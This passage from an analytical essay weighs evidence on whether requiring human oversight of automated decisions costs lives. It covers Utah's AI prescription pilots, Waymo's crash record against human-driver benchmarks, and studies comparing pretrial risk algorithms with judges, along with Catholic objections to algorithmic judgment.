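Since January 2026, Utah has been testing delegation on actual prescriptions. A program from the company Doctronic handles renewals of about 190 common drugs, including those for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, for patients who already take them. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes three phases, in which doctors first approve every renewal, then check 10 percent of them, and finally check a random sample. In August 2026, the pilot was still in the first phase. The later phases would hand a treatment decision to a program, which no. 74 of *Antiqua et Nova* forbids.

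In the first five months, the program recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. A second doctor reviewed the cases where the first wanted more information, and at least one doctor approved 97 percent of the program's recommendations. The program sent the other 28 percent of cases to a doctor, and reviewers thought it had been too cautious in 31 percent of these. At these rates, for every 1,000 requests, the program would recommend about 22 renewals that neither doctor approved and withhold a recommendation from about 87 that a doctor would have allowed.

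This is encouraging, but the doctors worked for Doctronic, and Utah has only begun an independent evaluation. The pilot also measures agreement with doctors rather than patients' health, so it can't show that the program is better than the doctors, because every disagreement counts against the program. According to the State of Utah, reviewers agreed with the program about as often as with one another, and most disagreements involved mild risks. That suggests the program is about as good as another doctor at this task, which is a reason to let it take over simple renewals but not to think that review causes deaths.

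The argument that a supervising physician might do harm depends on access to prescriptions. Matt Pavelle, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that patients' failure to take their medicine causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that difficulty in getting prescriptions accounts for about 30 percent of the problem. Pavelle's company sells a service meant to solve this problem, and the pilot hasn't shown that patients who use it take their medicine more regularly. But the mechanism is plausible. If doctors must approve every renewal and there are too few of them, some patients will run out of blood-pressure pills.

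In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension, complaining that nobody had consulted it. It warned that patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on outdated or inferior drugs for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a doctor was still approving every prescription, which answers the worry about the first phase but not the later ones. The board's point is a good one because the program's task is to decide whether a renewal is safe, while a doctor who sees the patient might notice that a different drug would be better. A study that counts only unsafe renewals would miss this benefit.

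In October, Utah went further and allowed an AI from Nolla Health to write first prescriptions for acne, choosing from a short list of skin treatments (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). A doctor must approve each prescription for the first 100 patients, review the AI's decisions after they are made for patients up to the 500th, and then check a weekly sample. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) lists two other new pilots, one for refills and one for care plans in pelvic floor therapy.

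Loosening supervision gradually is a sensible way to limit harm, but it doesn't reliably show whether supervision helps, because a change in results between phases could come from the patients, the software or the season. Once the program has passed its first phase, Utah could learn much more by randomly choosing which renewals a doctor must approve. This would compare results with and without supervision, which almost none of the research on diagnosis does, for a task where mistakes are usually mild and easy to correct.

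### Which tasks support the charge that review costs lives

The charge is most convincing where requiring a doctor means that patients wait or go without. The retinopathy trial supports letting a program examine eyes in a clinic that has no specialist, although the usual harm from a missed case is blindness, not death. The same reasoning would apply to a deadly disease if a program had done as well in a comparable trial. The charge may also be convincing for prescription renewals, if Utah or another state shows that patients get drugs they would otherwise have missed.

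In breast screening, the evidence supports using AI and having one radiologist instead of two read most mammograms. Banning AI would probably mean some cancers were found later, but there is no such evidence against requiring at least one radiologist to read each mammogram.

For the five tasks in the *JAMA* essay, critics have mainly shown that AI gives better answers than doctors on written cases and with actors playing patients. There is good evidence that adding a person makes AI's answers worse across tasks in general. The evidence is mixed in medicine, where the loss from adding a doctor was large in one experiment on diagnosis and negligible in one on managing care. With real patients, AMIE was about as good as the clinic's doctors, and in the K Health study the AI did better than doctors only after cases where its confidence was low were excluded. No study described here has compared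 deaths with and without a doctor's approval.

A hospital can therefore require a doctor to approve diagnoses and treatments without ignoring proof that the requirement kills patients. But the results on written cases are strong enough that hospitals and health ministries ought to test the requirement, starting with conditions where a mistake would do little harm. An authority that forbids even a low-risk trial has less excuse, because it prevents anyone from finding out whether its rule is safe.

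## Driving: what the crash record shows

Unlike most diagnostic programs, driverless cars have a long record of working alone in ordinary use, with injuries counted. Most of the usable record comes from Waymo, the taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Whether keeping a human at the wheel leads to more deaths depends first on how often driverless cars crash compared with people driving in the same places.

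### 271 million miles without a driver

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo, covers 56.7 million driverless miles and sorts the crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction relative to the human benchmarks was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo has since applied the same method to 271.3 million miles driven through June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The approximate crash counts below are calculated from the figures on its safety page.

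| Type of crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious or fatal injury | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% |

To build the human benchmark, Waymo's researchers start with the crashes that police recorded in the same areas and the miles people drove there. They leave out freeways, include only passenger vehicles, and count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. The second figure is the right comparison because Waymo's rate describes how often one of its cars is in a crash.

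The researchers then give more weight to the neighborhoods where Waymo drives most, because people crash more often in dense areas. For injury crashes, they also allow for the estimated 32 percent that people don't report to the police. They make no such allowance for crashes that cause serious injuries or set off airbags, which probably makes human drivers look slightly better than they are.

A crash counts against Waymo no matter who caused it. In July 2026, a driver in Los Angeles hit a woman who was pushing a cart across the street, then swerved into the opposite lane and struck a Waymo, according to the company's account in ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026). The woman was critically injured. Waymo classifies a crash by the worst injury to anyone in the whole sequence, so this would normally count as a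 serious-injury crash for Waymo, although its car apparently never touched her. This method avoids arguments about blame but usually makes the company's record look worse. The newsletter Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious crashes from mid-August 2025 to mid-March 2026 and judged that Waymo probably couldn't have prevented most of them.

The comparison doesn't adjust for the time of day, and none of the cities gets much snow. The cars drive only in mapped urban areas, and the results exclude freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little. The count of three serious crashes could also rise, because Waymo marks a case as unknown until it obtains the police report. Even if the count tripled to nine, the reduction would still be 84 percent.

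The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car safer than the average driver may still be more dangerous than a careful driver, a problem Sparrow and Howard recognized. Nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate directly. But to match Waymo, they would need an injury crash rate less than a fifth of the average driver's. That would be difficult even for excellent drivers, because they can still be hit from behind at a red light.

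### Checks from outside the company

Waymo chose this method and profits from the result, so independent studies are important. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organization funded by insurers. For *Rise of the machines* (2026), they read the federal reports on 736 crashes of self-driving cars from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even trivial contact, and the researchers judged that a reasonable person would have told the police about only 22 percent of the crashes.

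Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68 percent lower than the human rate of 4.06. For crashes with injuries, the reduction was 81 percent. The overall reduction varied by city, from 76 percent in Phoenix to 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo drove few miles, its crash rate was about the same as that of human drivers.

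The two benchmarks for human drivers differ greatly in San Francisco. Waymo puts the rate there at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Waymo's figure gives more weight to the busy streets where its taxis work, and Teoh and colleagues used the whole urbanized area and made no allowance for unreported crashes. Even against the lower benchmark, Waymo's cars had 76 percent fewer injury crashes.

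The comparison is also biased because nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymos that crashed, so fewer people could get hurt. This cannot explain the whole reduction, since Waymo also counts injuries to people outside its cars, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard. A study of insurance claims by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo, covering 25 million miles, also found a reduction, with 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers generally and 90 percent fewer than for people driving recent models.

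Waymo has a good safety record, but that record doesn't show that driverless cars in general are safe. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compares early driverless services in San Francisco with human-driven Ubers. Waymo crashed less often per mile than the Ubers, while Cruise, owned by General Motors, crashed far more often. Cruise stopped its driverless operations in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. A law that allowed all driverless cars because of Waymo's record would have allowed Cruise's too.

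Other companies must report their crashes but not their mileage. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that their crash rates therefore can't be calculated. Teoh and colleagues found ten crashes worth reporting to the police involving cars from Amazon's Zoox, but without mileage, that count could reflect a very low crash rate or a very high one. A government that wants to license cars on their merits could start by requiring every operator to publish its mileage.

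### Why the evidence on deaths is thinner

Traffic deaths are so rare per mile that even very safe cars must drive a very long way to show that they are safe. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated that a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its fatality rate was no worse than that of human drivers.

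The calculation is short. Let *F* be the chance of a death in one mile. The chance of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − *F*) multiplied by itself *n* times, which is very close to

*e*^(−*F* × *n*),

where *e* is about 2.718. To rule out a rate as high as *F* with 95 percent confidence, the fleet must drive so far that a car with that rate would have only a 5 percent chance of a clean record. Since *e*^(−3) is about 0.05, *F* × *n* must be about 3, and so

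*n* = 3 / *F*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Kalra and Paddock used a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and 3 divided by that rate is about 275 million miles. In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Koopman rounds the human rate to one fatal crash per 100 million miles and gets 300 million miles.

Waymo's 271 million miles are almost enough to meet Kalra and Paddock's standard for a record with no deaths, but Waymo's record includes two. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* describes a January 2025 crash in San Francisco, where a speeding car hit a stopped Waymo from behind and caused a pileup that killed one person. That September, a Waymo in Tempe, Arizona, was slowing to turn and yielding to a pedestrian when a motorcycle hit its rear corner, according to the company's report in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA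 SGO crash report*. Another car then hit the motorcyclist, who died. Neither death appears to have been Waymo's fault, but a comparison that counts deaths regardless of fault has to include both. With two deaths, the standard requires about 578 million miles.

Their human rate is not the best comparison for Waymo, however, because it covers the whole country, including freeways, and counts deaths rather than vehicles involved in fatal crashes. Teoh and colleagues' figures are a closer comparison. In the cities they studied, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times in 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, people driving Waymo's 271 million miles would have been in about six fatal crashes.

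| Outcome | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | 95% range for Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious or fatal injury | 58 | 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 |
| Fatal injury | 6 | 2 known | 0.2 to 7.2 |

The last column gives the range of averages consistent with the observed crashes, allowing for luck. For serious injuries, the top of that range is about 85 percent below the human figure, but for deaths the range includes the human figure. If Waymo's cars were exactly as deadly as human drivers, they would have two or fewer fatal crashes about 6 percent of the time. The evidence on deaths therefore leans in Waymo's favor but falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, and a third fatal crash would weaken it. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to report deaths separately.

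There is also indirect evidence that Waymo's software reduces deaths. Speeding, drunkenness and distraction cause many fatal crashes, and the software does not get drunk or distracted by a phone. When the company's researchers simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had caused the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These simulations are weaker evidence than Waymo's record on the road because the company ran them itself. The same forces cause serious injuries and deaths, so a 95 percent fall in serious injuries makes a substantial fall in deaths likely.

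The cars' past safety record can also be a poor guide to their future safety. *Limitations of Robotaxi Safety Claims with Phil Koopman* (2026), a podcast episode with an engineer who specializes in self-driving car safety, warns that companies keep changing the software and that cars may do worse in new cities. The calculation treats all 271 million miles as if one unchanging driver had driven them. A bad update installed in thousands of cars at once could cause several deaths before anyone noticed a trend.

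### What waiting for better cars could cost

If proof about deaths takes so long, a government must decide whether to allow driverless cars without it. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, also of RAND, modeled the effects of allowing the cars in the United States when they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver, or waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. They tried many assumptions about how fast people would adopt the cars and how fast the technology would improve. Over the long term, waiting never saved more lives, and in some cases it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

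One reason is that cars only slightly safer than human drivers would save lives every year that would be lost if the cars stayed in the laboratory. Another is that cars may improve faster once they are on the road, because engineers learn from the miles they drive. The model's results depend on its assumptions about the future, and applying them requires knowing when a car is 10 percent safer. By the methods in *Driving to Safety*, detecting a 10 percent difference in deaths would take roughly 55 billion miles of driving, or more than 250 years at Waymo's present pace of about 4 million miles a week. A government that followed the 10 percent rule would therefore have to rely on injury data, simulations and the company's assurances.

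Critics of early release also fear that a few shocking failures could turn the public against the technology. Teoh and colleagues write that two crashes, one in 2018 in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian and one in 2023 involving a Cruise car, were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down both companies' programs.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people a year die on a region's roads. Self-driving cars that are 10 percent safer than human drivers cover a fifth of the miles for ten years, saving 20 lives a year, or 200 in all. Cars that are 90 percent safer than human drivers then arrive and cover half the miles, saving 450 lives a year. If anger over the early cars' crashes delays the better cars by even six months, the delay causes more deaths than the early cars prevented.

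The same example gives a different result if the early cars are already very safe. If they prevented 80 percent of deaths, they would save 1,600 lives in the ten years, and the delay would have to last more than three and a half years to cancel out that gain. The danger of a backlash is therefore a good reason to keep out a car that is barely safer than a human driver, but it is a much weaker reason to keep out Waymo's cars.

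### Dangerous driving without a crash

Some dangerous driving never appears in crash statistics because nobody happens to be in the way. By the end of January 2026, Waymo's taxis had illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin at least 19 times in one school year, according to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International. Waymo had recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December to correct the software, but Austin's schools reported further incidents on January 12 and 14. This is a problem for Slotkin's argument that a software update can fix such faults, because the fix took longer than he implied.

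A person was partly responsible for the incident on January 12. Waymo's cars can ask remote staff for advice when they meet something unusual. The NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, reports that a remote agent in Michigan answered "No" to a prompt from the car, which then drove past the bus while its stop arms were out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The incident shows that a human check can fail at the moment it is needed, though not that remote advice is harmful in general. Because people are available to help the cars, Waymo's safety record does not measure the software alone.

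Later that month, a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The child reported minor injuries, and the NTSB and the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), opened investigations. Waymo said its computer model showed that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles an hour, faster than its car did. That may be right, but a careful driver might have slowed down earlier outside a school. The investigators are better placed than the company to judge. In June, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several drove past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*).

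These incidents don't outweigh 55 fewer serious crashes. They do show why a regulator should look at more than crash rates.

### Three ways to keep a human

A government that wants to keep humans in charge of driving could ban driverless cars, require a human operator on board, or allow only cars that a driver supervises. The evidence differs for each policy.

A ban on driverless cars is hardest to defend where Waymo already operates. In June, Waymo (2026) estimated that its cars were preventing one crash with a serious or fatal injury every eight days. If a city banned them and passengers went back to human-driven cars, most of the crashes prevented there would presumably return. Abraham assumed that driverless cars were safer when he argued that moral dilemmas shouldn't keep them off the road, and that assumption now has good support for Waymo's cars in the places they operate. Elsewhere,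 a ban may do no harm, because no driverless car has been shown to drive safely there.

Lawmakers have more often tried to require an operator on board. California's legislature passed two bills that would have required a trained human operator in heavy driverless trucks, Assembly Bill 316 in 2023 and Assembly Bill 2286 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. In 2025, Boston city councilors proposed requiring a human safety operator in every self-driving vehicle. State law required a specialist behind the wheel when New York City let Waymo begin testing that August. Labor unions have supported such rules partly to protect drivers' jobs, a serious concern but separate from safety.

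No good study compares the same driverless car with and without an operator. In early figures from San Francisco, Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often than supervised test cars, but the supervised cars came from many companies. Judging from Teoh and colleagues' data, an operator would have little to correct. Waymo's car was definitely or possibly the main contributor to only 10 of its 64 crashes, and it was standing still in 28. An operator who prevented all ten without causing others would have reduced the total by 16 percent. Operators might be more useful at school buses and closed ramps, where a person can easily recognize the danger and may have time to act.

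Operators aren't always watching, though. The operator in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 was looking at a phone. An operator could also be hurt in a crash, in a car that might otherwise have been empty. The larger harm is probably indirect. Paying someone to sit in every taxi would make rides more expensive, so people would take fewer of them. If the rule halved Waymo's miles and its former passengers used human-driven cars instead, there would be about one more serious crash every 16 days. The rule could therefore lead to more deaths even if no operator ever made a mistake, but how many depends on prices and on how people would travel instead.

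The third policy is already common. Many new cars offer partial automation, such as General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise, in which the car steers itself while a driver watches. According to IIHS, the monotony of supervising can make drivers less attentive, and many trust the technology too much. An NHTSA investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, closed in April 2024, identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers seemed to have played a part. More recently, NHTSA has been investigating Comma.ai, which sells a driver-assistance device, after crashes and deaths.

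Counts like these are a reason to doubt that a watching human makes a car safe. They do not show that partial automation is deadlier than ordinary driving, because they do not include how many miles people drove with it or how many crashes it prevented. A government that banned Waymo's taxis but allowed partial automation would be choosing the system with less evidence of safety, and it would gain little human judgment, since the software would still make nearly all the decisions.

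### Buses, speed limits and safer streets

Zipper (2026) argues in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that even if driverless cars prove less dangerous, there are many better ways to prevent fatal crashes. Cities can lower speed limits, redesign dangerous streets and run more buses and trains. These measures don't depend on any company's software improving, and they can protect people in places where robotaxis won't operate for years. The promise of driverless cars is a poor reason for a government to neglect these measures.

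Waymo replies that cities don't have to choose, because its cars are privately funded and also benefit from safer streets and lower speeds. That is mostly right. Redesigning one intersection doesn't stop a driverless taxi from preventing a death at the next, so the existence of other remedies can't justify a ban. It would be a good reason to object if a city spent its transit budget on subsidizing robotaxis.

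The two remedies can also conflict because robotaxis may add traffic or take passengers from buses. Per mile, Waymo's cars have about 18 percent as many injury crashes as human drivers, so they reduce injury crashes only if every 100 miles they drive, including empty miles between passengers, replace more than 18 miles of human driving. A taxi that carries someone who would otherwise have driven easily meets that condition. One that carries someone who would otherwise have taken a bus may replace no human driving, in which case it slightly increases the risk of a crash. Waymo is therefore mistaken when it replies that its service would have to increase total driving by more than 80 percent before it caused a net increase in crashes.

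## Risk assessment: judges, algorithms and mercy

In the United States, a judge usually decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant may go home until trial. The judge can release the defendant on a promise to return, or set cash bail, a sum the defendant must first deposit with the court. People who cannot pay stay in jail. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?* says that this decision is essentially a prediction of what the defendant will do, and that algorithms can make predictions too.

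A defendant released by mistake may injure or kill someone, while one jailed by mistake loses their liberty before any conviction and may come to harm in jail. The Minneapolis article describes a man who spent 83 days in jail before his trial, and *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* cites an estimate that detention costs a defendant about $30,000 in lost earnings and government benefits. A hospital can often follow a false alarm with another test, but a false alarm in court puts the defendant in jail. Showing that an algorithm releases fewer dangerous people would therefore prove little, since jailing everyone would have the same effect.

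The main studies measure missed court dates and new arrests, not deaths. They can show whether requiring a judge leads to more mistakes, but they are only indirect evidence on whether more people die as a result.

### Meehl and the broken leg

The claim that formulas predict behavior better than experts is older than these algorithms. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared experts' judgments of individual cases with predictions from formulas that combined a few recorded facts. He reviewed about 20 studies of outcomes such as success in training, recovery from mental illness and return to crime. In nearly all of them, the formula did at least as well as the experts.

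Meehl also gave defenders of human judgment one of their best examples. A formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, as he does most weeks. An observer who knows that the professor has just broken his leg should overrule the formula. A judge who overrules a risk score may likewise know something important that the score leaves out, or may mistake an ordinary fact for a good reason to overrule it.

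In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in criminal justice, Dyevre (2026) separates the questions of whether a tool predicts well, whether it predicts better than people, and whether judges decide better with its help. Dyevre concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### What the people in jail would have done

To compare a judge with an algorithm, researchers need to know which defendants would have offended if released, but they can observe this only for those the judge released. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, because the judge's decisions determine which defendants get a label of "offended" or "did not offend".

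*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used records of hundreds of thousands of arrests in New York City to train a program to predict defendants' behavior, then simulated letting its predictions determine who went free. With the same number of people in jail, the simulated rule cut failures to appear in court by up to about 25 percent. Alternatively, it cut the number in jail by up to about 42 percent with no increase in failures to appear. The simulation used this measure because New York law told judges to consider only whether a defendant would come back to court. Violent crime also fell in the simulations.

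Part of their method was to compare lenient judges with strict ones. Judges on the same court see similar defendants because cases are assigned almost at random. In an invented example, a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and 18 of them offend, while a strict judge releases 80 of 100 and 14 of them offend. Researchers can have the algorithm choose the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to jail hypothetically. If six of those ten offended, 12 offenders remain among the other 80, two fewer than among the 80 the strict judge released. Researchers know which of the 90 offended because all of them were released.

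This works only for making a lenient judge stricter, but both headline figures also involve freeing some people whom judges jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues assumed that these people would have behaved like released defendants with similar records, and tested how far their results depended on that assumption. The assumption could be wrong if judges noticed something worrying that the records left out. The study is good evidence that judges jail many of the wrong people, but the exact size of the gain is less certain, and no court tried the rule.

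### When judges overrule the score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges in a large mid-Atlantic city that was an early adopter of pretrial risk scores. The judges had an algorithm's advice and were free to reject it. The data begin in October 2016, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

Some judges override the algorithm because they are more lenient or more severe than it is. To remove this effect, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. At equal release rates, a judge who frees someone the algorithm would have jailed must also jail someone it would have freed. This swap improves on the algorithm's choice if the person jailed was more likely than the person freed to miss court or commit a crime.

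On average, judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. About 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm would have alone, and nearly 70 percent chose their overrides no better than chance. The remaining 10 percent beat the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. Angelova and colleagues report the same 90 and 10 percent figures in the published version in the *Review of Economic Studies*.

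The successful judges were similar to the others in age, politics and experience, though far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. They overrode the algorithm about as often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also put too much weight on an out-of-state address, which predicts little. After a different defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while free before trial, they became much more likely to jail low-risk people.

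Angelova and colleagues faced the selective-labels problem too. They looked at how misconduct rose as judges released more of the defendants below a given risk score, and extended the trend to estimate what would happen if a judge released all of them. They got similar results with other estimation methods, and when they counted only missed court dates, only new crimes or only violent crimes. Their study is stronger evidence that requiring a human decision brings errors back than any yet available in medicine, where most studies of the question used written cases. But it also shows that some judges correctly spot exceptions that the score misses, so a court that banned every override would lose their contribution. The court could instead measure each judge's record and let those with the best records overrule the score.

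### A randomized trial in Wisconsin

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a score that dozens of American jurisdictions use. It uses a defendant's age and criminal history to rate the risks of a missed court date, a new crime and a new violent crime. A local formula turns those ratings into a recommendation. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner, Imai and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 1,891 first arrests. In a random half of these cases, the judge saw the PSA's recommendation before choosing between cash bail and release.

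Seeing the PSA did not clearly improve the judge's decisions. Following its recommendations automatically would have been worse than leaving the decisions to the judge. It would have caused many more false alarms, where bail is set for people who would have committed no new crime if released, without clearly reducing missed cases. The extra false alarms would have been especially common for non-white arrestees.

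Random assignment solved part of the selective-labels problem. The two groups should contain equal shares of people who would stay out of trouble if released. If the judge released more of these people in one group, the judge must have set unnecessary bail for fewer of them, even though nobody knows which ones. Evaluating the PSA alone was harder, because no defendant's release depended on it alone. The researchers could see what defendants did when the judge released them against the PSA's recommendation, but not what defendants would have done if released when the PSA recommended release and the judge set bail. They therefore calculated the best and worst results that the data allowed.

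Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, was also too harsh when given the same facts about each defendant. Current models are far more capable, so this is poor evidence of how they would do, although no model can account for a fact, such as a broken leg, that is missing from its data.

The results cover only about 40 percent of the trial's cases, and some defendants given cash bail pay it and stay out of jail. Still, the trial used real decisions and random assignment, and it is serious evidence against the view that any algorithm on the market should replace a judge.

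### How both findings can be true

The Wisconsin trial and the mid-Atlantic study tested different tools on different judges and defined mistakes differently, which may explain why their findings seem to contradict each other. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed and compared how well judges and the algorithm chose whom to release, while Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated the PSA's recommendations as they stood, including the number of people they would detain.

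In an invented example, 20 of 100 defendants would offend if released, and the judge jails 25 of them, eight of whom would have offended.

| Invented decision-maker | Jailed | Missed cases | False alarms | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 25 | 12 | 17 | 29 |
| Algorithm, jailing as many as the judge | 25 | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Same algorithm, at a stricter threshold | 36 | 8 | 24 | 32 |

The algorithm is better than the judge at identifying who is dangerous, and a study that held the jailing rate fixed would show this. But if the county sets a stricter threshold, the algorithm makes more errors than the judge. The remedy then is to change the threshold rather than keep the judge.

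The published results don't show whether this happened in Wisconsin, because Ben-Michael and colleagues did not compare the PSA with the judge at equal rates. The PSA was stricter. It recommended cash bail for about 36 percent of defendants, compared with the judge's 25 percent. A stricter rule should catch more offenders, but the study found no clear sign that this one did. The PSA may have been a weak tool, since it adds up a few facts in the same way everywhere, whereas Kleinberg and colleagues' program could learn complicated patterns from a huge local dataset.

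The verdict also depends on how bad each error is. Let *w* be the harm of a false alarm, counted in missed cases. The total harm is then

missed cases + *w* × false alarms.

In the invented example, the judge's total is 12 + 17*w* and the stricter algorithm's is 8 + 24*w*, so the judge does less harm if *w* is above 4/7, or about 0.57. In Wisconsin, where a missed case meant releasing someone who then committed a new crime, the judge's total was clearly lower than the PSA's if *w* was at least 1.78. Below that, neither total was clearly lower. The PSA was not clearly better at any value from 0.01 to 100.

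In the 2024 preprint, Ben-Michael and colleagues find that for violent crime the judge was clearly better than the algorithm, even when a missed violent offender counts as almost three times as bad as a false alarm (*w* = 0.35). Only about 5 percent of defendants went on to commit a new violent offense, so most of the PSA's additional bail orders would have applied to people who weren't going to hurt anyone. But few people would equate an assault with an unnecessary bail order, and a critic who thinks a violent crime is ten times as bad can still say that the trial leaves the question open.

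### Harsher judges in Utah

A second trial had almost the opposite result. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 first arrests in four Utah counties, where judges again saw the PSA for a random half. The table, calculated from the two trials' figures, shows the share of defendants who faced something stricter than release on a promise to return.

| Place | Judge alone | Judge who saw the PSA | PSA alone |
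|---|---|---|---|
| Dane County, Wisconsin | 25% | 26% | 36% |
| Four Utah counties | 82% | 76% | 35% |

The PSA was about equally strict in both places, but the judges' strictness differed. Replacing them with the PSA would have meant more bail in Wisconsin and far less in Utah, so it can't be true in general that algorithms are harsher or more lenient than people.

In Utah, the PSA also seems to have been somewhat better than judges at distinguishing higher-risk defendants from lower-risk ones. In cases the judge decided without it, 17.4 percent of the people the judge released when the PSA's recommendation was against release were arrested again within two years, compared with 14.0 percent of those the judge did not release when its recommendation was release. That resembles the bad swaps in the mid-Atlantic city. But some of the second group spent part of the two years in jail, where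 they could not be arrested for a street crime, and Imai and colleagues warn that such raw figures cannot show whose decisions were right.

They also criticize risk scores in general. A score estimates what a defendant will do if released, but not whether setting bail would change it. Some defendants would stay out of trouble with or without bail, and some would be arrested either way. Bail keeps others from committing a crime, and it pushes still others into one, perhaps because they lose a job. A high score is a reason to set bail only if bail would help, and it may help one defendant but not another with the same score.

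Imai and colleagues therefore give no single answer to whether the PSA improved Utah's decisions, because that depends on how heavily one weighs a new crime, bail itself and regret over having held someone who would have been harmless. The more weight bail gets, the more often the data favor showing judges the PSA, because the PSA made them more lenient. Statisticians cannot set these weights, so if a legislature does not, each judge will do so in private.

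### Is mercy an objection to prediction?

The main religious objection would remain even if an algorithm predicted perfectly. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (no. 94) rejects identifying "the uniqueness of the person" with a set of data, especially in "social scoring", where AI evaluates people by their behavior, characteristics or history. It also quotes Pope Francis, who urged caution about delegating judgments to algorithms, fearing that data about people's past would carry society's prejudices. He refused to let algorithms exclude mercy, forgiveness and the hope that people can change.

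In no. 102 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, quoted by Peter's Path (2026), Leo repeats Francis's words. He worries that important decisions, such as those on jobs, credit, public services and reputation, may be "fully delegated" to systems without mercy or hope. He adds that a system may look neutral and still reinforce its designers' stereotypes.

Neither paragraph mentions courts, but the demand for mercy toward people seeking loans should presumably extend to people facing jail. A score based on age and criminal record also fits no. 94 closely, because it mostly measures past behavior. Leo's phrase "fully delegated" leaves room for a judge to consult a score and then decide.

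People are free and can surprise everyone, but this doesn't make risk scores wrong, as the objection might be taken to imply. If a score puts a man's chance of arrest at 30 percent, most people like him can be expected to stay out of trouble. Hope is also compatible with an unfavorable prediction, since a mother may know that her son will probably steal again and still hope that he won't. If hope made judges' forecasts more accurate, their overrides should have improved on the algorithm's predictions, but in the mid-Atlantic city most did not.

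The objection is stronger against how courts use predictions. Jailing a man because others with his record went on to offend punishes him for what they did. Even if 70 percent of such people offend, he may be among the 30 percent who don't, and he can't prove it while he is in jail. On this view, even if his record is a fact about him, it does not settle what the court owes him.

This is a powerful argument against jailing anyone on a prediction, so it applies equally to a judge who predicts from experience. A defender of human judges has to add that a judge can expect a man to offend and still decide, for his sake, to give him another chance. A program can only follow a rule. Someone could adjust its threshold to favor young offenders, for example, but that leniency would apply to a whole category rather than respond to one person's remorse or changed life, as mercy does.

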